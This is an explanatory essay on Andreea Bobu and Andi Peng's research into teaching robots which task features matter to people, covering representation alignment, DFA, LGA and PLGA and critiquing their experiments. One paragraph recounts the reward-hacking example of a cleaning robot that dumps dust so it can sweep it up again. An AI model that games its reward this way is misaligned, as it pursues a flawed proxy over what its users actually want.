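# Andreea Bobu and Andi Peng on teaching robots which features of a task matter to people

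## How robots learn the wrong features, and how Bobu and Peng stated the problem (2022 to 2024)

A robot that works around people can learn its tasks from them when they show it what to do, correct it or rate its attempts. This works well only if the robot picks up on the same aspects of a scene as its teacher. Between 2022 and 2024, the robot learning researchers Andreea Bobu and Andi Peng studied cases where the robot does not, together with Julie Shah, Pulkit Agrawal, Jacob Andreas and others.

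The owner of a robot arm might teach it to carry a mug of coffee from the kitchen counter to a desk by guiding it through the task five times. Each recorded run is a demonstration, an example of a person, or a program standing in for one, doing the task. The robot's software uses the demonstrations to build a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns the robot's observations into actions. Training a policy to copy the actions in demonstrations is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared difference between its actions and the demonstrator's.

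Suppose the mug was red in all five demonstrations and always stood to the left of the sink. A network that steers the arm towards anything red on the left matches the recordings exactly as well as one that steers it towards the mug. The link between redness and the right action is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with the task and fails in new settings. If the mug is later white and stands on the right, an arm that relies on this correlation reaches for a red sponge instead. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this kind of difference between the situations a policy met in training and those it meets in use. A policy can also cause one itself. Bobu and Peng (2022) note in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that once a cloned policy drifts away from the demonstrations, its errors compound.

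A feature is one describable aspect of a scene or movement, such as colour, position, the tilt of the cup or its distance from a laptop. A state abstraction is a simplified version of the observation that keeps the features relevant to the task and hides the rest. With colour hidden, the arm could not have learned to rely on red. But somebody has to know what to hide, and that depends on the owner. A feature is task-relevant if a change in it should change what the robot does. Colour is therefore task-relevant for a person who drinks coffee from the red mug and keeps the white one for tea, but task-irrelevant for the owner who takes coffee in any mug.

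Instead of copying people's actions, a robot can learn a reward function, which scores states or trajectories by how well they serve what the person wants. With a good reward function, the robot can work out its own movements in a kitchen where nobody has demonstrated anything, because the function captures part of why the owner moved the arm in a certain way. But the function computes these scores from features, so the wrong features can make the scores wrong too.

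### The people and the papers

Bobu earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now an assistant professor at MIT, where Bobu's lab studies robots and other agents that learn from people. Peng began a doctorate at MIT in 2020 and joined the AI company Anthropic in May 2024. Peng later left Anthropic and is one of the five founders of the startup Humans&, according to eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. Their joint work on this problem consists of the 2022 workshop paper, a longer formal statement of it, "Aligning Human and Robot Representations", and three methods.

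*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes DFA, a method that asks the user after a failure which changed feature should not matter. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes PLGA, which uses a language model to infer a preference that the user left unstated. PLGA builds directly on LGA, a method from *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), which Bobu did not co-write. ALGAE, also from 2024, adds missing features to a reward function; ML Anthology's bibliography page for Bobu lists her and Peng among the paper's seven authors.

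### Two representations of one scene

In 2022, Bobu and Peng argued that demonstrations teach a robot how to do a task but convey only indirectly what matters for it. They proposed that the robot first ask people for input about features, then use those features to learn specific tasks. One such input, from Bobu's earlier research, is the feature trace, in which a person guides the robot from a state where a feature is strongly present to one where it is not. The software gets many comparisons from that single movement. The workshop paper also describes ways a robot's training can stop fitting its job. The robot may be trained in a laboratory, where breaking a few mugs is fine, and then work in a home, where it is not. It may have to handle a mug shaped like an octopus. Its users may also want different things, such as coffee as fast as possible regardless of mess, or coffee without any spills.

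The longer paper, *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), formalizes this problem. It circulated as a preprint in 2023 and appeared in March 2024 at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction. The paper starts from the fact that neither the person nor the robot can observe the full state of the world. The person relies on sight and hearing, while the robot has camera images and the angles of its joints. Each condenses these observations into a representation, and according to the psychology the paper draws on, people leave out much of what the task does not require. The person then acts on their own representation, but the robot's learning algorithm treats those actions as if they had come from the robot's.

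Suppose the owner steers the mug in a wide arc around a laptop near the edge of the desk, and the robot has a feature for distance to the edge but none for distance to the laptop. The algorithm can fit the arc only with the features it has, so it learns a reward function that penalizes being near the edge. When the laptop is in the middle of the desk the next week, the robot carries hot coffee straight over it. The reward function is wrong even though the owner demonstrated the task well. In imitation learning, the equivalent result is a policy that links the right actions to the wrong circumstances.

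Bobu and colleagues set four goals for a robot's representation. It should capture every aspect of the task that matters to the person, so that it can express the person's true objective. It should leave out irrelevant aspects, which can lead the robot to learn spurious correlations. Teaching it should take as little of the person's time and effort as possible. And people should be able to interpret it, so that they can check what the robot has learned. Bobu and colleagues use "representation alignment" to mean how well the robot's features capture those the person uses, without extra ones.

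The paper connects the completeness requirement to value alignment, the wider problem of getting machines to pursue what people want rather than a flawed statement of it. It uses an old textbook example in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects, so its best policy is to dump the dust on the floor and sweep it up again. This is reward hacking, or earning high reward in a way the designer never intended. Bobu and colleagues trace the failure to the representation, which includes the amount of dust collected but not whether the robot covers the whole house or adds dust to the floor.

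That seems right but incomplete. A designer cannot penalise dumped dust if the robot has no feature for it. But even a robot with that feature will keep dumping dust if its reward function gives the feature no weight. Good features make it possible to state the right reward, but somebody still has to state or learn it. Bobu and Peng are suitably careful in writing that an aligned representation "may ensure" that the robot captures what the objective depends on.

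### A score for alignment

To make the desiderata precise, Bobu and colleagues define a score that compares the robot's features φ_R with the person's features φ_H:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

The matrix F is a linear map that estimates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's features, with fixed weights. The expression between the bars is the difference between the estimated and actual features in one state (strictly, one sequence of states), and the formula squares these differences and sums them over all states. "Min" means that the formula uses the F that makes this sum smallest. If the robot lacks a feature that the person uses, some error usually remains even with the best F, and the minus sign turns that error into a lower score. The other term subtracts a fixed penalty λ, which the designer chooses, for every feature the robot has.

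The error term covers completeness, and the penalty covers irrelevant features. The restriction to linear maps accounts for human effort, since a simple map takes fewer labelled examples to fit than a complicated one. Interpretability has no term of its own. Bobu and Peng think it follows almost automatically, because a robot with a good F can show the person how its features translate into the person's, but they add that the translation must be in a form people understand, such as language or pictures.

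Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three states and the person cares about two features. Distance to the laptop has the values 1, 2 and 0 in those states, and cup tilt has the values 0, 0 and 1. Let λ be 0.1.

| The robot's features | Smallest squared error | Number of features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and tilt | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Distance, tilt and eight irrelevant features | 0 | 10 | −1.0 |
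| Distance alone | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |

The robot that has only distance reproduces distance perfectly, so its error of 1 comes entirely from tilt. The true tilt values are 0, 0 and 1, but the robot can only estimate them as some multiple c of the distance values 1, 2 and 0. The squared error is c² + 4c² + 1. Its minimum is 1, when c is zero.

In general, the cluttered robot scores −10λ and the robot without tilt scores −1 − λ. The scores are equal when λ is 1/9, and above that value the cluttered robot scores lower. At λ = 0.2, for example, it scores −2.0 and the robot without tilt scores −1.2. It is doubtful that anyone should want that ranking, because more varied demonstrations can teach a robot to ignore clutter, but no number of them will teach it to hold a cup level if it cannot represent tilt. When Bobu and colleagues recomputed some older results with their formula, they set λ to 0.0001.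 At that setting, the eight irrelevant features in this example lower the score by 0.0008 and the missing one still lowers it by 1, so the score depends almost entirely on missing features.

The ranking can also depend on the form of the linear map. Ordinary regression includes a constant term, which the formula leaves out. Adding one reduces the distance-only robot's error from 1 to 1/6, because the only state in which the cup tilts is also the only one at zero distance from the laptop. The robot's score rises to about −0.27, far above the cluttered robot's. This coincidence is a spurious correlation in the measure itself, and summing over more varied states would weaken it.

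A less artificial difficulty arises when a person minds tilt only if the mug is full, so the feature in their head is tilt multiplied by fullness. A robot with separate features for tilt and fullness has all the information it needs, but a linear map can't multiply two features together, so the robot scores as misaligned. Bobu and colleagues defend linearity by citing empirical work in which linear maps are a good stand-in for low complexity. This is a sensible convention, but a robot could score badly under it and still be easy to teach.

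### Four kinds of representation

Nobody can search every possible representation for the one with the highest score, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve their equation. Each existing method instead uses a particular type of representation, despite its weaknesses. The team reviewed over 100 papers and found four such types.

The simplest approach is to train one large network to turn raw camera images into actions. This keeps everything the camera recorded, but even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and the network has to find the few things that matter among them. The authors wrote in 2023 and 2024 that good performance can take up to thousands of demonstrations per task. What the network learns is also hard for people to inspect.

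A feature set is the opposite approach. Each feature has its own function, such as one that returns the distance between the gripper and the table. Learning from a feature set takes far less data, and a person can read the features. But someone must think of every feature in advance or teach the missing ones later, and a robot with the wrong set will misinterpret its user, as in the example of the laptop and the edge of the desk.

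Learned embeddings lie between the two. A network compresses the observation into a short list of numbers. Some methods train the network without human labels, on proxy tasks such as reconstructing the image or predicting what happens next. The user does not have to label anything, but the designer has to invent good proxy tasks, and the numbers may not correspond to anything a person has in mind. Other methods use human input about the representation itself, such as direct labels. This brings the embedding closer to the person's features but takes more of the person's time.

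Finally, graphs store objects and their relations, such as "mug", "table" and "on top of". They are easy to read but hard to build, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of objects. People also have to supply much of the content or find large data sets to learn it from.

The review concludes that better structure improves alignment and task performance, "but always with the unavoidable tradeoff of more human effort". The kind of effort depends on the representation. People must collect data for raw observations, build and extend feature sets and graphs, or design proxy tasks for embeddings.

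The paper cites only three studies that measured alignment, and each shares at least one author with it. In one, by Mycal Tucker, Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah, embeddings trained with human task data were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, Bobu and others taught a robot its features one at a time and cut the alignment error to a third of that for raw observations, but with noisy features the error was about as large as with raw observations. The third found that embeddings trained with human input usually did best but scored badly when they had too little of it. None of the three tested graphs. Together they are decent evidence that correct structure helps and that faulty structure can wipe out the gain, but they give little support for the word "always".

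All these comparisons also depend on a known, "ground truth" set of human features, which Bobu and colleagues used when they recomputed the results of two of the studies. A robot in a home has no such set, because the user's features are in the user's head. One could ask the user for the features' values state by state, but Bobu and Peng had already remarked in 2022 that people are notoriously imprecise at giving such numbers. The robot could also watch for human input that its features fail to explain, but it would then have to decide whether a feature is missing or the teacher was clumsy, which both papers count among the unsolved problems. The score can therefore rank methods in an experiment where the researcher has fixed what the person cares about, but an owner cannot use it to find out how well aligned a robot at home is.

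Psychologists and neuroscientists have long faced the same obstacle. In the survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) discuss the robot question alongside work on brains, cultures and image models. Bobu and Peng are both among its more than thirty authors, and it came out in the journal TMLR in 2025. The survey treats a person's internal state as something researchers can reach only through measurements such as brain scans or judgements of similarity. It also reports a study of learning from few examples which suggests that more alignment is not always better. Models whose representations were very close to people's or very far from them generalised well, while those in the middle needed much more data.

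## Correcting a robot after a failure by asking the user what matters (2023)

DFA questions the user only after a failure, so it does not need a full list of the features that user cares about. Peng and colleagues presented the method at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2023.

Their running example is a household robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory, where all the mugs were ceramic or metal. Its new owner says "get my mug". The mug is glass, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. From the crash alone, the owner can hardly tell whether the glass, the table, or the mug's position confused the robot.

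### A new material or a different goal

The glass is an example of a state shift, where the scene differs from those in training. In a reward shift, the user's goal differs from the one the factory trained the policy for. In another of the paper's examples, the factory teaches the robot to fetch apples when it hears "get the fruit", but the user would be happy with any fruit.

Whether the material is task-relevant depends on the owner, as it did with the colour of the coffee mug. An owner who considers the glass object a mug wants the robot to handle it like a ceramic one, so the material is task-irrelevant. If the owner calls it a cup instead, "get my mug" does not include glass objects, and the material is task-relevant. The robot cannot tell which kind of owner it has from the camera image and the instruction, because they are identical in both cases. The factory could not have decided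 this in advance either, because its customers may disagree.

Peng had already worked on this distinction in *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* (Peng, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper without Bobu. It aimed to distinguish agents that have misunderstood the goal from agents that don't know how to reach it. Peng's master's thesis, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (2023), then joined DFA to the formal account of representation alignment.

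How to repair the policy depends on the user's answer. If the material is irrelevant, the robot has already learned the right movements and only has to learn that they also apply to glass. Data augmentation can teach it this by creating new training examples that vary part of an old one but keep the correct response. For instance, it can change the mug's color in a recording and keep the arm's actions the same. If the material is relevant, augmenting the data this way does harm because it trains the robot to ignore something the user cares about.

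### From one failure to 81 demonstrations

DFA first runs the policy and asks the user whether it succeeded, since the system is not told what this user wants. After a failure, the user gives one demonstration from the same starting point. The system then searches for a counterfactual version of the starting scene. This version changes as little as possible while leading the unchanged policy to act as the user did.

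To search, the system describes the scene as a list. Every object has a value for each feature, such as "red" for colour, and a row of zeros means that the object is absent. An editor changes entries in the list and turns the result back into an image. The policy runs in the edited scene, and the system looks only at the actions that come out, so it needs no access to the network's insides or its training data. In symbols, it solves

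min_Δφ Σ_{i,j} 1[Φ(s₀)_{ij} ≠ Φ(s₀^cf)_{ij}]  subject to  |a_t^cf − a_t^h| < ε for every time step t

Here Δφ is the set of edits, s₀ is the scene in which the policy failed and s₀^cf is the edited scene. Φ turns a scene into its list of features, indexed by object i and feature j. The bracket is 1 for each entry that differs and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of edits. The constraint requires the policy's actions in the edited scene, a^cf, to differ from the user's actions in the real scene, a^h, by less than a small tolerance ε at every step.

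Suppose turning the glass mug into a ceramic one makes the policy's actions match the owner's. Turning the mug ceramic and the table oak also works, but it takes two edits, so the search returns the mug edit alone. Removing the coffee table is also a single edit, but if the robot still reaches for the wrong place, that edit fails the constraint. Sometimes two single edits both pass, and the formula cannot choose between them, which is one reason DFA shows its result to the user.

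The system shows the user the failed run next to the successful run in the edited scene, along with the feature it changed. It then asks whether that feature should matter for the task. Peng and colleagues call the successful run a counterfactual demonstration. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting robot training data, uses the term for a demonstration that a person gives from the starting point of a failed attempt. In DFA, that would be the user's demonstration.

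If the user says no, the system copies the demonstration once for every value of the feature, editing the images and keeping the user's actions. It then fine-tunes the policy (trains it a little further) on these copies. In VIMA, the most complex of the paper's three simulators, an object can have 81 colours, so one demonstration becomes 81 if colour is irrelevant. If shape is irrelevant too, the 29 shapes allow 81 × 29 = 2,349 combinations. "I want to demonstrate with just one mug," Peng said of the aim in MIT AeroAstro's *A faster way to teach a robot*.

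If the user says the feature matters, or if the search finds no suitable edit, the fine-tuning set contains only the original demonstration. The cycle starts again if the robot still fails. DFA therefore saves effort only when the changed feature doesn't matter to the user. An owner who distinguishes glass from ceramic has to teach the difference through demonstrations.

Copying the actions also assumes that the same movements suit every value of the feature, which is a safe assumption for colour but less so for shape. An owner can truthfully say that any mug will do, but the robot will still need a wider grip for a wider mug. Peng and colleagues specify that the glass mug is similar in size and shape to the ceramic ones. Grip also matters less in their simulator, because the arm in *VIMA* (2022) picks things up with a suction cup in most tasks. A user's "no" describes what the user wants,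 so it seems that a home robot would need a separate check on whether the old movements still work.

### Tests with people

The experiments used three simulated settings and no physical robot.

| Setting | Task | Features the system could edit |
|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | Reach a coloured goal in 20 steps | Colour (4 values) |
| Minigrid | Pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 steps | Colour (4 values for most objects) |
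| VIMA | Pick up an object with a robot arm and place it on another | Shape (29 values) and colour (81 values) |

Most of the 81 "colours" are probably patterns. The simulator has 17 plain colours and 65 image textures, according to *Wonderful Team* (2024), a later paper that also used it.

Peng and colleagues trained the policies for the first two settings on only ten demonstrations each. They then caused failures by changing an object's colour or shape, adding a distracting object, or changing something the editor could not alter, such as an object's location.

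A pilot study with five people tested whether users could manage without counterfactuals. Each saw five VIMA tasks and had to select the features that mattered, and none did better than chance. Two people chose too many features because they did not know what might affect the robot. The other three chose too few. For the instruction to put an object on the blue pan, they selected the goal's colour but not its shape, because it did not occur to them that the goal could be anything other than a pan. This is a good reason not to ask people for a complete list, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot spot the cause of one particular failure, which is easier.

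In the main study, 20 people at MIT answered that easier question. About a tenth of them had worked with machine learning. Each person did 12 tasks, for 240 responses in total. They watched the robot fail, named the object and feature they thought responsible, and said whether the feature should matter for a goal the researchers had assigned. Counterfactuals made people more accurate at naming the cause in all three settings (p < .001), with the largest improvement in VIMA.

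This benefit is unsurprising because the counterfactual shows the same scene with the responsible feature changed, so a participant can identify the feature by comparing the two runs. In actual use, DFA also tells the user which feature it changed, so the user's main job is to judge whether that feature matters. The study measured this judgment separately. When a counterfactual conflicted with the assigned goal, for instance by showing a red object to someone whose goal was "go to the blue object", participants rejected it 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly from those for irrelevant changes (p < .001), so they were not just approving whatever they saw.

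The remaining 21% could do harm. If someone wrongly says that colour does not matter, a VIMA robot gets 81 demonstrations that teach it to ignore colour. Peng and colleagues tested fine-tuning only on changes that really were irrelevant, so they did not measure this harm. It is also unclear whether people would make more or fewer such mistakes at home. They would know their own goals better than goals from an instruction sheet, but their own might be vaguer than "go to the blue object".

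### One group or two?

The paper calls the study "between-subject", which means each participant gets only one condition, and it refers to a baseline group and an experimental group. But as the paper describes the procedure, everyone answered in both conditions, always in the same order. For each task, the researchers "first" showed the failed behaviour and asked their questions, and "next" showed the counterfactual and repeated the questions.

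The number of responses doesn't show whether the study used one group or two. Twenty people with 12 tasks each give 240 responses if each person answers once per task. If everyone answered twice, there would be 480, unless the researchers counted each pair of answers once. With a single group, some of the improvement could come from a second attempt at a question about the same failure. Two groups would avoid that problem, but an even split would leave only ten people in each, and one group might happen to be better at the tasks. The chi-squared test also treats all answers as independent, although each person gave at least 12. Counterfactuals probably do help, since they come so close to displaying the answer, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

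A later study from Bobu's group, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had a cleaner design. Twelve people gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions, with participants spread evenly over the six possible orders. The robot gave no guidance in the first condition, carried out the task as it currently understood it in the second, and named the feature it was uncertain about in the third. Naming the feature raised the normalized reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 without guidance and by about the same amount, 0.016, after people had watched the robot. The learning algorithm also gave the named feature extra weight in the third condition only, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result fits DFA's premise that watching a robot go wrong tells people little about which feature to correct.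 The support is indirect because the robot in this study named the feature in words and showed no counterfactual.

### How much fine-tuning helped

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which features to vary before fine-tuning. The first varied all features at random, with no human input. The second varied the correct feature as often as unaided participants had identified it and chose at random the rest of the time. The third did the same, but used the higher accuracy of participants who had seen counterfactuals. The fourth always varied the correct feature, as an upper bound for comparison. The researchers tested each resulting policy on ten tasks that fitted the user's goal.

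More accurate feedback gave better policies. Peng and colleagues chart the size of the differences but give no success rates in the text. The ranking of the two human conditions was nearly guaranteed, because if varying the correct feature works better than varying features at random, choosing correctly more often will also work better on average. The experiment mainly shows that targeted augmentation works better than random augmentation. None of the four conditions gave the robot several real demonstrations instead of edited copies, so the comparison does not show how many demonstrations DFA saves a person.

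No participant gave a demonstration either. An oracle, a program that can already do the task, supplied them all. This spared people some work but probably also made the search easier, because the constraint requires the policy's actions to match the demonstration at every step. In Minigrid, someone who goes right and then down fails to match a policy that goes down and then right, even if both reach the goal. A person guiding a real arm would pause and wobble, so the search might find no match for a perfectly good demonstration. Peng and colleagues mention that other distance measures could compare whole trajectories, which would help, but they did not test any.

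Newer methods adapt a policy during use without asking anyone. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers from a robot's motion how its body responds to commands and corrects the next commands accordingly. This raised the average success of five policies under eleven simulated physical changes from 27.8% to 62.9%. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also learns from the gap between predicted and observed outcomes, but tests this only on physical unknowns such as friction or an object's centre of mass. A robot can discover a heavy load this way because the load changes how the arm moves. Whether the owner counts a glass as a mug doesn't change the arm's motion, so a person still has to answer DFA's question.

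### The list, the editor and the search

DFA assumes that somebody has already listed the features that can change. Peng and colleagues require the list to cover only some of the causes of failure. When the cause is missing from the list, the system finds no counterfactual and has only the one demonstration to learn from. DFA can therefore help a robot ignore irrelevant features, but it cannot add missing ones. Users are also limited to saying whether a feature such as colour matters, so they cannot specify that blue and green are fine but red is wrong.

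It also assumes an editor that can change one feature and leave everything else alone. For this, Peng and colleagues point to increasingly realistic simulators and to programs that edit images from text instructions. Image editing alone would not be enough for most household tasks. An image editor can put a ceramic mug in the first picture of the kitchen, but each later picture depends on how the robot moves, and only a simulator can provide those later pictures. VIMA avoids most of this difficulty because each action is a complete pick-and-place movement. According to MIT AeroAstro, the team hoped in 2023 to try DFA on real robots next and to generate new data faster.

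Finally, the search was exhaustive. A VIMA scene can contain four objects, and changing the shape or colour of one of them allows 4 × (28 + 80) = 432 single edits. If the shapes and colours of all four can change at once, there are about 30 trillion combinations. The search can stop early if a small edit works, but if the real cause is outside the list, it has to try everything. Peng and colleagues concede that brute force may be impractical and that their version relied on privileged information about the order of the objects. To shorten the search, they checked whether an object's presence affected the policy at all before trying out its colours and shapes. They also suggest searching by gradient descent, or learning from earlier tasks which features are likely to be responsible. Peng's methods from 2024 use a language model to narrow down the features.

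## Choosing features with a language model and inferring unstated preferences (2024)

DFA asks people about one feature at a time, and only after the robot has failed. Many of these questions have obvious answers. A robot told to "bring me the fruit" should consider an orange on the table and ignore the drill beside it, and a language model trained on enough human writing will usually give that answer without help. LGA, which Peng's team presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in May 2024, uses a language model's common knowledge to choose the features before the policy is trained.

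### Turning an instruction into a mask

LGA first describes the scene in text. On a real robot, one program divides the camera image into objects and another names them, which gives a list such as "water, orange, drill" with each object's position. GPT-4 then takes the list and the instruction and keeps the entries that matter for the task. The system converts the shortened list into a mask, an image in which every pixel of a relevant object is one and every other pixel is zero. The policy trains on these masks and never receives the instruction.

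Peng and colleagues tested the method mainly in VIMA, the simulated tabletop from the DFA experiments. The simulator supplied the objects' outlines and names, so the first step could not introduce errors there. GPT-4 answered a yes-or-no question about each of the simulator's 110 object types and colours, such as whether the object in "bring me the heart" could be pink. Because each question covers only a type or a colour, the answers can specify red hearts but cannot specify red apples and green pears without also including green apples.

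The mask has no colours, so a pink heart looks the same as a red one of the same size in the same place, and the policy cannot learn to depend on redness as the coffee robot did. But the policy gets no information about anything GPT-4 leaves out. A plain mask also marks both a block to sweep and a pan to avoid with ones. Peng and colleagues suggest refining the mask with graded values, for instance to highlight areas the robot should avoid.

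### LGA against cloning and manual selection

The main experiment had 13 scenarios. In nine the arm picked up an object and placed it on a pallet, in two it rotated an object, and in two it swept a block past an obstacle. An oracle gave between 10 and 50 demonstrations, and each policy was then tested on 20 scenes. At every number of demonstrations, policies trained on selected features succeeded more often than behavioural cloning, whether GPT-4 or a person selected the features. The feature lists also determined which objects appeared in the training scenes, so some of the gain may come from better examples rather than the masks.

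Eighteen people from the MIT community tried both manual selection and LGA, and half started with each. For manual selection, they typed the relevant types and colours into a file. For LGA, they corrected a list that GPT-4 had already filled in. LGA took them significantly less time (p < .001), with similar success rates. Some of the time saved was typing time, because a complete answer to "bring me the heart" includes all 81 colours.

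To score the policies, the first three authors decided themselves which objects satisfied each instruction. Their published lists are debatable in places. The simulator includes the letter T, but their list for "a consonant with a warm color" omits it, while GPT-4's includes it. They also counted a pan as something to drink water out of, while GPT-4 returned only the bowl and the container. GPT-4 made mistakes too, such as listing plain yellow for a vowel with multiple colours. These disagreements probably don't change the comparison with cloning, but they mean that "success" partly measures agreement with the three authors' judgments.

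Two further experiments tested robustness, each with 50 demonstrations. In the first, the test scenes contained new textures or an extra object, and LGA beat a form of cloning strengthened by adding noise to the demonstrations. In the second, the training scenes contained a tomato or an apple, while the test scenes contained both and the commands included a new one, "bring me a fruit". LGA again did better. So did a variant whose policy received the original image alongside the mask, and which therefore still has information about any object that GPT-4 wrongly discarded.

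### When the instruction leaves something out

LGA fails if the user cares about something the instruction doesn't mention. The PLGA paper, from the HRI conference in March 2024, illustrates this with the instruction "throw away the can". The user guides the robot straight to the bin when a shirt is on the floor, but around a drill, because they want it to keep away from electronics. They never state this preference, so GPT-4 drops both the shirt and the drill, and the two scenes get the same mask. A policy then receives the same input for both scenes, so it can't copy both routes. Training that minimizes the squared error would at best produce the average of the two.

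PLGA treats such a conflict as a sign of a hidden preference. It goes through pairs of demonstrations and picks out those for which

‖τ − τ′‖² > κ  and  f(s, ℓ) = f(s′, ℓ)

Here τ and τ′ are the two recorded trajectories, s and s′ are their starting scenes, ℓ is the instruction and f is LGA's abstraction. The first part requires the trajectories to differ by more than a threshold κ, which was 0.2 in the simulations. The second part requires LGA to give both scenes the same abstraction, which rules out differences that the instruction already explains. For example, if the can stood somewhere else in the second scene, the robot would need a different route regardless of the user's preferences, but the masks would also differ, so the pair would fail the second condition.

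For each such pair, the system sends GPT-4 a list of what the scenes have in common and what only one of them contains. It also tells GPT-4 that the user took different trajectories and asks for likely preferences, each with a confidence score. The scores must add up to 1. Comparing scenes reduces the number of possible preferences to consider. A single scene with ten objects has 1,024 combinations of objects that a user might care about, but these two scenes differ only in the shirt and the drill.

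PLGA then adds the highest-scoring preference, such as "avoid electronics", to LGA's question about which features matter. The drill now stays in the mask, and so would a laptop, even if it appeared in no demonstration. The policy still learns from the demonstrations what to do about these objects.

Finding suitable pairs was easier in the simulator than it would be in a home. Target objects appeared in only three positions, so identical masks were common, whereas a can in a real kitchen rarely stands in exactly the same place twice. The oracle also never changed its route without a reason. A person may take a detour because the phone rang, and PLGA would then search for a preference that doesn't exist.

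### When the robot should ask

PLGA also uses the entropy of the scores, H = −Σ p log p, to decide whether to ask the user for more information. Entropy is low when one candidate has nearly all the probability and high when many candidates share it evenly. If it is below 1.0, the system accepts the top candidate. Otherwise, it asks the user to describe their preference in words.

Suppose GPT-4 gives "avoid electronics" a score of 0.9 and "avoid sharp objects" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33, so the robot goes ahead. If GPT-4 instead gives four candidate preferences 0.25 each, the entropy is about 1.39 and the robot asks.

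| Scores | Entropy | What PLGA does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | Accepts the top candidate |
| Four candidates at 0.25 | 1.39 | Asks the user |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.69 | Accepts the top candidate |
| 0.7 and six candidates at 0.05 | 1.15 | Asks the user |

Using base-2 logarithms gives larger entropies but the same four decisions. The robot acts on a guess with a score of 0.51 but asks about one with a score of 0.7, because entropy measures how widely the scores are spread, not how likely the top guess is to be wrong. Requiring a minimum score for the top guess would avoid this.

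Peng and colleagues checked whether entropy rises when GPT-4 has little information. They compared general preferences, such as avoiding hot objects, with three personal ones: a favourite food, a preferred dish to put food on and a particular type of object to avoid. Entropy was higher for the personal preferences (p = 0.005). They used this comparison to choose the threshold of 1.0, so it is unclear how well that threshold would work for other tasks.

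### Simulated preferences and real users

In the first test, PLGA had to guess preferences without any questions to the user. The test covered nine preferences that most people might share but that the instructions never mentioned, such as wanting a ripe tomato, putting a pan down on a stable surface or sweeping food around a hot stove. Each policy learned from 20 demonstrations, half with the relevant feature present and half without it. The test scenes included objects or colours missing from the training data.

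PLGA tended to do better than LGA and cloning, but the difference was significant for only four of the nine preferences. Chance alone would usually produce fewer than four, since nine tests at the 5% level give fewer than one false positive on average. The researchers measured each policy's success on just five test states, so the results are noisy, and they acknowledge that more trials may be necessary. They also chose preferences that a language model should be able to guess. The results modestly support PLGA under favourable conditions.

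Twelve people then took part in a study of personal preferences. They read short background stories, such as having guests over for dinner, and expressed their wishes both by stating a preference in a sentence (PLGA) and by editing a list of features that the language model had proposed (LGA). Participants found that stating a preference took less effort and was less frustrating (both p < .001) and less mentally demanding (p < .05), which the researchers described as unsurprising.

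Ratings of perceived performance did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). Peng and colleagues take this to mean that the easier method involved "no loss in performance quality", but a study of twelve people could easily miss a moderate difference. The procedure they describe also doesn't mention participants watching a trained robot, so the ratings probably reflect how well people felt they had done.

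The policies' success rates are better evidence. Policies trained on the participants' stated preferences succeeded more often than those from PLGA without questions, LGA or cloning. The advantage was significant over LGA (p < 0.05), which the researchers call the strongest of the three alternatives. So when preferences were personal, guessing them worked no better than ignoring them, and the improvement came from asking participants.

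One weakness is that Peng and colleagues measured success against the feature lists that the same participants had edited in the LGA condition. They defend this by citing earlier evidence, including the DFA paper, that people can select the features that matter to them. But participants in that paper's pilot study did no better than chance. The task was easier here because people were describing their own wishes and started from a proposed list, though that list may have influenced their choices.

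### Confident guesses about unusual people

A language model guesses one person's preferences from what many people have written. If the user steers around a drill, "avoid electronics" or "avoid sharp objects" is a sensible guess. But this user might avoid the drill because it belongs to a neighbour, and not mind the robot stepping over their own laptop. If GPT-4 still gave "avoid electronics" a score of 0.9, the robot would not ask. So PLGA is least likely to consult people whose unusual preference resembles a common one. The experiments did not test this, because the general preferences were typical and the personal ones were of types that GPT-4 could not guess confidently.

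Peng and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote, where they warn that text from the internet "does not capture a representative sample of human preferences globally". More information about the user doesn't necessarily help. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) tested seven language models and found that a demographic profile improved five models' average match with people's values, but only by moving their responses towards a demographic prototype. The models' default responses also correlated with one another (between 0.59 and 0.93), so replacing GPT-4 with a different model might not remove the bias. That study examined text, not robots, but *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, similarly warns that a robot that starts from a stereotype may keep adapting to it even when the user's behaviour doesn't fit. The user can at least reject the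 suggested feature in DFA, but PLGA has no step for correcting a guess it has accepted.

The entropy rule would catch these errors if the model's confidence were low whenever its guess was wrong. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the one whose stated confidence best matched its accuracy. The format of PLGA's prompt may help a little. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews research in which asking for several candidates with probabilities that add up to 1 often made stated confidence more accurate, though it made it less accurate on some tasks. Those tests used questions with known answers. Peng and colleagues did not report how often the preferences that PLGA accepted were correct, which one would need to know to judge the threshold.

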